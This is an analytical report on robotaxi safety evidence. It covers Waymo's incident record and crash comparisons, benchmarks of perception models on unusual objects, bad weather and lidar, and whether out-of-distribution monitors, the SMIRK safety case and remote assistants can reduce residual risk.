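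Waymo also argues that its low crash rates show its vehicles can handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. The argument is convincing for situations that often lead to crashes, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, which the company says its vehicles encounter regularly. It is much less convincing for a closed lane or a stopped school bus, where a vehicle can make the same mistake dozens of times without hitting anyone.

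An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police told FOX 7 Austin that children were less safe when a Waymo vehicle illegally passed their bus. A Waymo spokesperson replied that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Both statements can be correct, because the first is about one fault and the second is about pedestrian injuries overall. The lower number of injury crashes is a good reason to allow the vehicles on the streets, but it doesn't justify tolerating this fault.

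Critics also object to the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study, and human drivers do include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association takes nearly the opposite view in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, complaining that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The average human driver is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace ordinary traffic with robotaxis, but not for deciding whether Waymo should fix a known fault before returning to freeways.

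People also disagree about whether to treat a fleet as one driver or as thousands. Twenty-four construction-zone incidents among roughly 4,000 vehicles is about one per 170 vehicles, which would be unremarkable if each vehicle had its own driver. A single driver who entered 24 construction zones in seven months would probably lose their licence. Treating the fleet as one driver is more accurate for judging whether a fault will recur, because the vehicles share their software. For estimating harm per mile, the number of vehicles and the distance they drive also matter. The DMV's order is compatible with both views, since it took Waymo off the freeways without stopping its service on city streets.

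IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The national database consists of crash reports, so a vehicle that drives through an occupied work zone without touching anything may never appear in it. To detect such faults early, regulators would need reports of these near misses, along with the number of work zones, school buses and dark junctions that the fleet passed safely.

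## How much worse do perception models perform on unusual objects and conditions?

Researchers can test perception models before a crash or citation reveals a mistake, by collecting unusual objects and measuring how many the models find. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested standard detectors whose recall fell from between 40% and 53% on ordinary driving images to between 5% and 13% on unusual objects. Newer methods are much better at flagging unusual objects in photographs, but lidar methods still miss most of the objects in a recent benchmark. Part of the performance gap between ordinary and unusual objects comes from how researchers choose the unusual ones.

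### Collecting and scoring unusual objects

The simplest way to test a perception model on an unusual object is to put the object on a road and drive towards it. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, filmed 37 kinds of obstacle this way with two cameras, including a pallet, a tyre and a toy car. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, used lidar as well as cameras. They chose objects absent from their training data, such as a surfboard, and posted a spotter at each end of a quiet road to warn of approaching cars. They also drove for several hours on public roads, but only 2 of their 70 sequences show objects they came across by chance.

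Pasting unusual objects into existing images takes less work than photographing them on real roads. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) inserts animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes street scenes. It also includes a relabelled part of Lost and Found, without the sequences in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real images. One track contains web photographs of unfamiliar objects, such as animals and odd vehicles. The other contains photographs of obstacles on roads, most of them taken by the researchers.

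Li, Chen and colleagues instead searched three existing driving datasets. For the largest, ONCE, which has a million scenes, they automated most of the work:

1. Remove the lidar points on the ground and group the rest into objects.
2. Discard objects that overlap with background, such as trees and buildings.
3. Discard objects that a detector already recognises as common, such as cars.
4. Have people check what remains.

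About 0.1% of ONCE's scenes remained after selection. People picked scenes from the two smaller datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, using existing labels for uncommon objects. Xu and colleagues selected the data for Waymo's long-tail dataset in a similar way.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Selection | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | 2,104 labelled images from 112 sequences | Two cameras on a car | Staged obstacles | Share of obstacle area detected, against false alarms |
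| Fishyscapes (2019) | 275 test images with real obstacles; 1,000 with pasted objects | Lost and Found; Cityscapes | Objects missing from Cityscapes | Average precision over pixels |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) | 100 images of anomalies; 327 of obstacles | The web; mostly the researchers' own photographs | Objects outside Cityscapes' 19 classes; obstacles on the road | Average precision over pixels; F1 score over objects |
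| CODA (2022) | 1,500 scenes with 5,937 objects | KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE | Automatic search and human review | Average recall |
| STU (2025) | 70 sequences, 51 of them for testing | Lidar and eight cameras | 68 staged sequences, 2 chance finds | Panoptic quality |
| Waymo's long-tail dataset (2025) | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | Waymo's driving logs | Automatic filters and human review | Match with paths that experts prefer |

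A detector draws a box around each object it finds. The overlap between that box and the labelled box is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Average recall is the proportion of objects found, averaged over minimum overlaps from 50% to 95%, so both missed objects and poorly fitting boxes lower the score.

A segmentation model labels every pixel. In the anomaly benchmarks, it also scores how unusual each pixel is, and evaluators calculate average precision over the pixels. Panoptic quality multiplies how well the outlines fit by an F1 score for finding objects, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

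### Results from 2016 to 2022

Pinggera and colleagues compared the two camera views to test whether each small patch of the image lay flat, like a road, or stood upright. They did not try to recognise the obstacles, because they could not know in advance what these would be. Their method could detect objects 5 cm high at a distance of 20 metres. On the test sequences, it covered an average of about 40% of each obstacle's area, with three false alarms per image.

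Blum and colleagues tested a segmentation model that scored 80.3 out of 100 for outlining ordinary objects in Cityscapes. They treated low confidence as a sign of an unusual object. On the Lost and Found images, this method achieved an average precision of 1.8 out of 100, while random guessing would score 0.3. The model outlined familiar objects well, but its confidence was almost no help in finding unfamiliar ones. The ordinary and unusual scores use different measures, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The best alternative method scored 34.3 on the unusual objects, but it required retraining the model, which lowered its Cityscapes score to 70.5.

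The pasted images were a less reliable test. One method scored 78.9 on objects from the web that the researchers pasted in March 2019, but only 41.9 on those pasted in June, after the researchers had made the pasting more realistic. The objects had changed too, but the method had probably been detecting signs of editing as well as unusual objects.

A method can also score well on pixels while missing small objects, because large objects contain most of the pixels. The best method that Chan and colleagues tested reached a pixel-level average precision of 85.5 on anomalies and 85.1 on obstacles. It missed 85 of the 262 anomalies and 136 of the 388 obstacles, about a third in each case, even when an overlap of just over 25% counted as a detection.

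CODA allows a direct comparison, because it uses average recall for both ordinary and unusual images. It also gives credit for a box under any label, so a detector that calls a dog a pedestrian has still found it. The table shows three of the detectors, in percent:

| Detector and training data | Ordinary images | CODA, all objects | CODA, common classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 |
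| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 |

RetinaNet had the best result on CODA, at 12.8%. A detector designed to report unknown objects scored 59.7% on ordinary images but 8.3% on CODA.

### Leading methods in 2026

Scores on the camera benchmarks have since risen steeply. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare their own method with others published since 2021. The table sets the best results they list beside those that Chan and colleagues reported in 2021, all as average precision:

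| Benchmark | Low confidence, 2021 | Best method, 2021 | Best listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0 | 85.5 | 96.6 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7 | 85.1 | 95.3 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public images | 5.6 | 64.9 | 93.6 |

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) then set a new record on the obstacle track using two large pretrained models, DINOv3 and SAM3, which were left unchanged. DINOv3, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, turns an image into features. *SAFe* adds a small model trained to estimate how common each feature is among roads, cars and other Cityscapes classes, and treats uncommon features as signs of an unusual object. SAM3 outlines objects, and *SAFe* uses the outlines to average the scores over each object and remove false alarms on road, pavement, vegetation and sky. Removing these alarms could also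 erase a real hazard, for example if SAM3 outlined a flat piece of metal as part of the road.

Large pretrained models have helped most with small obstacles. PixOOD, which uses DINOv3's predecessor, scored 93.6 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, while UNO, which builds on a conventional segmentation network, scored 74.8. But on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies, UNO scored 96.3 and PixOOD 68.9. LARAD, which also starts from a pretrained model, came first on those anomalies with 96.6 but scored 77.8 on Lost and Found. A method chosen for its score on one benchmark could therefore do poorly on another kind of object.

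The pretrained models may also have learned from pictures of the same objects, because SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images and many pretraining images both come from the web. If so, the objects are not corner cases for these models under the definition that Schmidt and colleagues propose. A model that has learned what a zebra looks like may be better at detecting one on a road, but its score is weaker evidence of how well it would detect objects it has never encountered.

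### The remaining gap in lidar

Nekrasov and colleagues' lidar model scored 52.7 for panoptic quality on ordinary objects, while the best of five standard anomaly-detection methods scored 8.8 on unusual ones. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raised the score on unusual objects to 25.0 in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with the score on ordinary objects almost unchanged at 52.4. They created artificial obstacles for training by raising irregular patches of road in recorded scans, and corrected for the model's bias towards common classes. Average precision over lidar points rose from 5.2 to 61.3.

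The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The new method found 25.6% of the objects in the hidden test sequences, while one of the 2025 methods had already found 26.1%. The published scores imply that the older method raised about 89 false alarms for each object it found, and the new one about 1.5. A vehicle that braked for every false alarm from the older method would be unusable, so the reduction is real progress, but both methods missed about three-quarters of the objects. Some of these misses may be partial detections, because a detection counts only if its outline overlaps the object by more than 50%.

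On the 19 validation sequences, the new method found 50.5% of the objects, twice the share it found on the test sequences. The older method did about equally well on both, so the test sequences do not seem much harder in general. The researchers may have chosen settings that happened to suit the validation objects.

### Planning and language models

A model can outline an obstacle and still drive into it, so Waymo's long-tail dataset scores the path a model plans. Xu and colleagues considered existing tests inadequate. On nuScenes, for example, a model can score well without using camera images by extrapolating the vehicle's past movement. A common measure, the distance between the planned path and the one the vehicle actually took, penalises other safe choices. Collision checks require the position of every road user, which is hard to label for a flock of birds.

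Experts rated three possible five-second paths at critical moments, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model scores well if its path is close to those the experts preferred. Some of the cities appear only in the test set, so models are also tested in unfamiliar places. But the dataset contains no ordinary driving for comparison, so researchers can use it to rank models on unusual situations but not to measure how much worse they do there than elsewhere.

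Many developers hope that vision-language models, which learn from text as well as images, will supply knowledge about objects that driving data lacks. *HERMES* (2026), for example, adds its own long-tail descriptions to Waymo's dataset to train and test a vision-language driving system. Results so far are mixed. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a gain of 6.4 points over an earlier method on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies.

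*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches 92.8 on the same track and 75.0 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, both below the best methods without language. The 75.0 depends on text prompts for unusual objects, and a list of prompts, like a list of labels, can be incomplete. Results are worse for planning. *ExceptionDrive* tested seven planners, several of them built on language models, on recorded scenes with hazards edited in, and they drove into the hazard area in 78% to 92% of cases.

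### Fog, snow and night

There is much less evidence about bad weather and darkness than about unusual objects. Only 4% of CODA's scenes show rain, and 9% are at night. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra images of obstacles at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because they differed so much from the training data. Excluding them makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but it removes the images on which the methods were most likely to fail. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced the ComsAmy benchmark to fill this gap by combining varied weather with a wide range of unusual objects. Schmidt and colleagues made a foggy version of Lost and Found for the same purpose.

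In Herd and colleagues' test on BDD100K, recall for people was 65% overall but 23% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure is based on only 22 people. If they are independent cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 45%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Schmidt and colleagues' artificial fog had a milder effect, but the results are not directly comparable, because finding people is harder than outlining roads and buildings, and the light is also poor in real fog at dawn or dusk.

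None of the object datasets described here tests sensor faults, such as a dirty lens or a failed lidar.

### Why scores fall

Much of the drop occurs because detectors are trained on a fixed list of labels. More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to classes outside the usual lists. Training treats anything without a label as background, so a detector learns to ignore a pram or a dog just as it learns to ignore a tree. Detectors trained on BDD100K, which had the longest label list of the three training sets, generally did best.

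Ignoring the class names that detectors assign doesn't raise their scores much. Some detectors first propose boxes that might contain an object and then classify each one, but the proposals alone scored at most 10.6% on CODA. Scores also fell substantially for common classes such as cars and cyclists, so labels don't fully explain the drop. Those examples were often unusual, and came from cities and cameras that the detectors had not trained on. Blum and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Lost and Found, where some methods raised false alarms on car parks and industrial streets that looked different from Cityscapes.

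Small and distant objects give a model little information. The average anomaly in SegmentMeIfYouCan covers 4.12% of the image, and the average obstacle 0.10%. A typical object in STU returns fewer than 50 of the roughly 100,000 lidar points in a scan. STU scores models only on objects within 50 metres that return at least five points. A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², so a perfect score on STU would not show that the car could detect debris early enough to stop on a motorway.

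Models can also be confident about a wrong label. Blum and colleagues give the example of a segmentation model labeling a tiger as a person. Li, Xiang and colleagues show a lidar model labeling an armchair as road. The first mistake may be harmless, since a vehicle should stop for either, but the second could cause a collision.

The confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which converts the model's raw scores *z* into probabilities:

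*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>.

Only the differences between the scores affect the result. With three classes, raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the first class a probability of 98.7%. Scores of 2, −3 and −3 give the same probability, although the input fits every class less well. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the function cannot indicate that the input fits none of the classes.

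Familiar surroundings make such mistakes more likely. Most large objects on a road are vehicles, and one of Nekrasov and colleagues' models confidently labelled a chair in the road as "other vehicle". A familiar object can also be dangerous because of where it is. A method that looks for unfamiliar textures may not flag a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the middle of a lane, because both are common beside the road.

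Mu and colleagues addressed this by training on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved background objects from Cityscapes onto the road. They believe this attention to layout also explains their method's lower score on Lost and Found, where many obstacles are tiny and isolated.

### How much a low score proves

CODA's selection method exaggerates the drop. Li, Chen and colleagues discarded the objects in ONCE that one detector recognised as common, so other detectors with similar weaknesses were bound to do badly on the rest. RetinaNet scored 12.8% on the whole of CODA but 10.2% on the ONCE part, which supplied 4,413 of the 5,937 objects. If each object counts equally, it scored about 20% on the remaining objects, which is about half its ordinary score of 40.4%, compared with about a quarter for the ONCE part. The recordings also come from different cities and cameras, so the filtering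 may not explain the whole difference.

Strict scoring lowers the numbers further. On the KITTI part, a standard detector found 8.3% of large unusual objects when its boxes had to overlap the labelled ones by 50%, but 28.8% when 30% was enough. A vehicle may need only a rough box to slow down.

A vehicle may also avoid an object that its cameras fail to recognise. On the same images, Li, Chen and colleagues' automatic search, which starts from groups of lidar points, found 44.9% of the large objects at an overlap threshold of 50% and 63.9% at 30%. The search removes points near the ground, so it would miss a low plank. A vehicle without lidar could use geometry from two cameras, as Pinggera and colleagues did, but their method missed a square timber in one scene because it was so low. Detecting an object without identifying it also helps only if the planner responds to it, and Uber's system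 assumed that unknown objects would stay still.

The detectors tested in CODA were research models from 2022 or earlier, not the complete systems in robotaxis. Their low scores are good evidence that ordinary training leaves gaps, and developers can use the missed objects to look for the same gaps in their own models. But the scores are a poor guide to how often a particular vehicle would hit something, because that also depends on its other sensors, its planner and how often it encounters such objects.

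High scores are also hard to convert into a failure rate. If a method found all 388 obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.8% on its miss rate, but only if the obstacles were independent and representative of those on real roads. The researchers chose the obstacles, which cover only 31 kinds of object in 8 places. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". A detector that finds every obstacle in it, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, could still miss an overturned trailer.

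## Can detecting unfamiliar inputs make up for missing tests?

A vehicle whose developers never tested it on an overturned trailer could still avoid one if it detected something unfamiliar ahead and slowed down. Developers try to achieve this with out-of-distribution detection. A monitor scores how unlike the training data each input is, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. An assurance argument could use the monitor like this:

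1. Tests show that the vehicle handles familiar inputs safely.
2. The monitor flags all other inputs.
3. The vehicle responds safely to every flag.
4. The vehicle is therefore safe even on inputs that no test contained.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but there is evidence against each premise. Models also make errors on familiar inputs, monitors miss many unfamiliar inputs and most of their alarms can be false, and no single response to an alarm is safe in every situation. A monitor may still reduce risk, and developers can partly measure whether it does.

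### How a monitor scores an input

The simplest monitors use the perception model's softmax confidence and treat a low value as a sign of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that this method still competes with newer ones. But softmax ignores the overall level of the model's raw scores *z*, so scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the same confidence as scores of 2, −3 and −3. The energy score takes that level into account:

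*E* = −ln Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>.

The two inputs have energies of −10.01 and −2.01. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so a threshold of −5 would flag only the second.

Other monitors use the features that a network computes before it chooses a class. They measure how far an input's features *h* lie from the average features *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> of each known class *c*, usually with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

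*M* = min<sub>*c*</sub> (*h* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>).

The covariance matrix *Σ* describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, *M* is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average, so an input three standard deviations away scores 9.

A monitor can also use a separate network called an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor scores each image by its reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

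### Why most alarms can be false

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen novel input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

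Another common metric is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Developers set the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of novel inputs, then measure what share of familiar inputs it also flags. Some papers, including the one by Li and colleagues, use a similar name for the share of novel inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Neither metric takes into account how rare novel inputs are. If a share *π* of frames is novel, and the monitor flags a share *d* of novel frames and *f* of familiar ones, then

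share of alarms that are true = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 is novel, and a monitor flags 95% of novel frames and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 5,300 is true. At 10 frames a second, that is 1,800 false alarms an hour. The same monitor could still look excellent in a paper, because its AUROC is 99% if the scores of familiar and novel frames follow bell curves of equal width.

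Combining frames can make the monitor much more reliable. Suppose a novel object stays in view for one second (10 frames), and the vehicle responds only if the monitor flags at least 6 of those frames. If errors on different frames are independent, the monitor detects 99.99% of novel objects and raises a false alarm in about 3 of every million ordinary seconds. Nearly four in five alarms would then be true.

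But a shop window that looks odd in one frame usually looks odd in the next nine, so combining the frames usually won't remove the false alarm. If just 1% of the falsely flagged frames come from things that look odd for the whole second, about 50 of every 100,000 seconds produce a false alarm, and only 1 alarm in 50 is true. If all the false alarms persist, combining frames doesn't reduce them at all. Waiting for more frames also takes time, as Uber's one-second delay in emergency braking did, and a car at 70 mph travels 31 metres in a second.

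### Novelty is a poor guide to error

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well. When they brightened a set of small test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that flagged every brightened image would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one.

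The classifier can also be wrong about a familiar image. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty monitor, which flags every novel image and no others. In most of their tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.

The share of errors that occur on familiar inputs could be far higher in driving, where novel inputs are rarer than in these tests. Suppose a model is wrong on every novel frame, which make up 1 in 100,000, and on 1 in 1,000 familiar frames. In 100,000 frames it makes about 101 errors, and a perfect novelty monitor catches one of them. A developer could reasonably rely on ordinary tests for familiar inputs if they show that the remaining errors are rare and harmless enough, but an average score can hide a group of people whom the model nearly always misses.

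*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could predict that a standard object detector had missed a person in a photograph. On ordinary images, three novelty monitors had AUROCs between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing. The paper's own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's successes and failures using features from both the detector and a large pretrained model, reached 92.9%.

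With the monitor set to reject 5% of the images that the detector handled correctly, recall for people rose from 64.3% over all images to 84.5% over the accepted images. Recall rose because the monitor removed images in which the detector was likely to miss someone, not because the detector found more people. A moving vehicle would still have to respond to the removed images somehow.

The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, tattoos and bad weather. Average recall was 29.1% without a monitor, 34.2% with the new monitor and 32.8% with the best novelty monitor. Learning from past errors therefore helps most with errors like those in the training data, and corner cases are the least likely to produce such errors.

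A vehicle can use several monitors together. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combine three in a system that detects runways for landing aircraft. One checks whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, another checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a third checks for signs of failure inside the model. The domain and the training data can differ considerably: only about 64% of the initial training images fell within their defined domain, so they removed the rest.

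*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check inside the model. The monitor would reject a confident answer, even on a normal-looking image, if the features that the model usually relies on were absent. On a road, such a check might catch a detector that reports a pedestrian without having found anything like a head or legs. It would not catch a pedestrian that the detector missed unless developers extended it to cover missed objects.

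### What a monitor cannot learn from familiar data

Developers usually have plenty of familiar inputs to train a monitor on and few or no novel ones. Many boundaries fit the familiar data equally well, and the best one depends on novel inputs that the vehicle has not yet met. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines when such detection is learnable, meaning roughly that a method can get close to the lowest possible error with enough data. The paper proves a condition that every learnable case must meet and uses it to show that learning is impossible in several settings.

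They add that some assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several problems that were impossible under the stricter definition become learnable under a weaker one, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. The theorems therefore don't rule out useful monitors, but they are evidence against a general guarantee. A developer who does not know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

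Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that a novel input may produce neither low confidence nor a large feature distance. They argue that low confidence shows only that a model is unsure which known class fits, and that a large feature distance shows only that the model's features are unusual. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could flag dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, where 50% is chance, because the network had not needed to learn any feature that separates dogs from cats. A perception model that only has to separate pedestrians from vehicles may likewise lack features that distinguish a person on crutches from other pedestrians.

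Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which gave it information that no real monitor would have. Even with features from a very large pretrained model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of images. They call this error irreducible, but their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might do better.

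Giving the model an extra class for "anything else" works only if the training examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of other things were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

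The researchers also object to monitors that estimate how common an input is in the training data, because a rare input does not necessarily come from a different distribution. This objection matters less for an assurance argument. If developers define corner cases by low density, as Schmidt and colleagues do, they want to flag rare inputs. But the estimates can be poor, and a modern image-generating model failed badly at this task in experiments by Li and colleagues.

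Developers also have to test the monitor, and they can do so only on a finite set of unusual inputs. Even a perfect score on that set would not show how often the monitor misses kinds of object that nobody thought to include, which are the ones it was supposed to catch.

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may miss familiar things in a new combination. Dario and colleagues detect novel images with a deliberately simple monitor that checks brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. Koopman gives the example of a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. An image of that student would probably have ordinary values for all four properties. A monitor that examines each detected object separately would also find only a familiar person and a familiar sign. To flag the image, a monitor needs features that represent how the person and the sign are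 related.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete assurance argument that relies on a novelty monitor. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. It is designed for a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, and a human drives the car at up to 70 km/h.

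When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs that part of the image. SMIRK brakes only if the reconstruction error is low enough and the result passes simple checks, such as whether the pedestrian is on the ground.

The safety claim requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians and to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The monitor supports only the second requirement. It runs after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it can cancel a detection but cannot find a pedestrian the network missed.

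The researchers generated all their images in the simulator, with eight human figures and five geometric shapes. They kept different figures for development, internal testing and independent verification. The table gives the results for objects within 80 metres:

| | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|
| People | a casually dressed woman; a man in business casual clothes | a businesswoman; a child; a construction worker |
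| Shapes | sphere, cone | cube, pyramid |
| False positives without the monitor | 444 | 330 |
| False positives with the monitor | 13 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians without the monitor | 173 | 210 |
| Missed pedestrians with the monitor | 193 | 2,972 |

On the internal test data, the monitor removed nearly all the false positives and added only 20 missed pedestrians. On the verification data, it added 2,762, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. In these images, the monitor would have cancelled braking for a person the network had correctly detected. The construction worker's clothes probably looked unfamiliar because the autoencoder had trained on only three figures, all in casual or business clothes.

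The monitor prevented fewer mistakes than the drop in false positives suggests. About half of the original 330 false positives were pyramids. The others were children the network had detected but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

SMIRK still met its main requirements with the monitor. False positives had to stay at or below 0.1% of images within 80 metres, and the monitor reduced them from 0.21% to 0.015%. The network had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, and the monitor lowered its detection rate from 96.1% to 94.4%. A further requirement limits how often SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive images. With the monitor, this happened in 2.3% of sequences, up from 0.13%. Borg and colleagues compare that figure with a limit of 3%, but their written requirement sets the limit at 1%, which SMIRK would exceed.

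In simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, although too late to prevent two collisions. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with a shape. Four of the pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker. Four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, so they do little to offset the results on single images.

SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after rejecting an object once, it never brakes for that object. The monitor wrongly rejected an average of 1.8% of images in the verification data. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would have a 17% chance of rejecting a pedestrian at least once in 10 frames. The true figure is probably lower because rejections tend to cluster, but the rule can only increase the number of people SMIRK fails to brake for.

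The design makes some sense for driver assistance. When the monitor raises an alarm, SMIRK leaves the decision to the driver. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing about sudden, needless braking. A robotaxi has no driver, so ignoring an unfamiliar object could be the most dangerous response.

### Slowing, stopping or calling for help

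An alarm shows that something is unusual, but may not show whether it is a plastic bag or a person lying in the road. Slowing down is often the best first response because it does little harm if the alarm is false. If a car slows from 40 to 30 mph, its braking distance at 7 m/s² falls from 23 metres to 13. But slowing is not enough if the car then continues into the hazard, as a Waymo vehicle did at a flooded road.

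Hard braking can prevent more collisions, but the detector needs a much lower false-alarm rate because a car behind may not stop in time. Stopping completely may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman who was underneath it. The vehicle has to understand its surroundings to choose the right response, but an alarm is evidence that it may not understand them.

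Robotaxi companies therefore also use remote assistants. Koopman considers them essential for general robotaxi service with current technology, and gives four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

1. The vehicle has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant needs an adequate understanding of the situation, including what happened before the call. A live view may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit, or whether the vehicle has already passed a "road closed" sign.
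3. The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the vehicle remotely.
4. Dangerous mistakes by assistants have to be acceptably rare, which requires training, qualification and monitoring. A vehicle that asks about the colour of a traffic light cannot correct a wrong answer.

The first condition depends on how well the vehicle's monitor works, because an overconfident model will not trigger a request for help. The third rules out remote help for most sudden hazards. A car at 40 mph travels about 180 metres in 10 seconds, so an assistant is mainly useful once the vehicle has slowed or stopped. Waymo's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin failed the fourth condition, and possibly the second.

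False alarms also take up assistants' time. In the example where 1 alarm in 50 was true, each vehicle would raise 1.8 false alarms an hour. If a fleet of 4,000 vehicles passed all of them to assistants, and each took a minute to answer, false alarms alone would keep 120 assistants busy at all times. A company could reduce the number of false alarms by raising the threshold, but the vehicles would then ask for help less often when they need it.

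Koopman also claims that every automated-vehicle incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. This is too broad, because no call for help would have prevented the fatal 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo vehicle and the car behind it. The conditions are more useful as a list of what a company must show before it counts remote assistance as a safeguard.

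### Does the monitor lower the remaining risk?

No safeguard is perfect, and a monitor only has to reduce the residual risk, so even one that misses half of all dangerous inputs may be worth having. Koopman similarly argues that the question is whether developers can deal with enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not whether they can catch them all.

Whether a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs makes a vehicle safer depends on the harm its false alarms cause as well as the harm it prevents. Suppose a vehicle without a monitor would crash 10 times in a million encounters. A monitor raises the alarm in time in 6 of those cases, and the vehicle's response prevents 5 of the crashes. The monitor also raises 10,000 false alarms. The total falls from 10 crashes to 6 if 1 in 10,000 responses to false alarms causes a crash, but rises to 15 if 1 in 1,000 does.

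To measure the benefit, developers have to count dangerous errors instead of novel inputs. Dario and colleagues use three suitable quantities. Safety gain measures the model errors the monitor filters out, residual hazard measures the errors it accepts, and availability cost measures the correct outputs it rejects. Their runway test counts every image with an error equally. For a road vehicle, developers would also need to weight errors by the harm they could cause and check that each alarm came early enough for the response to work.

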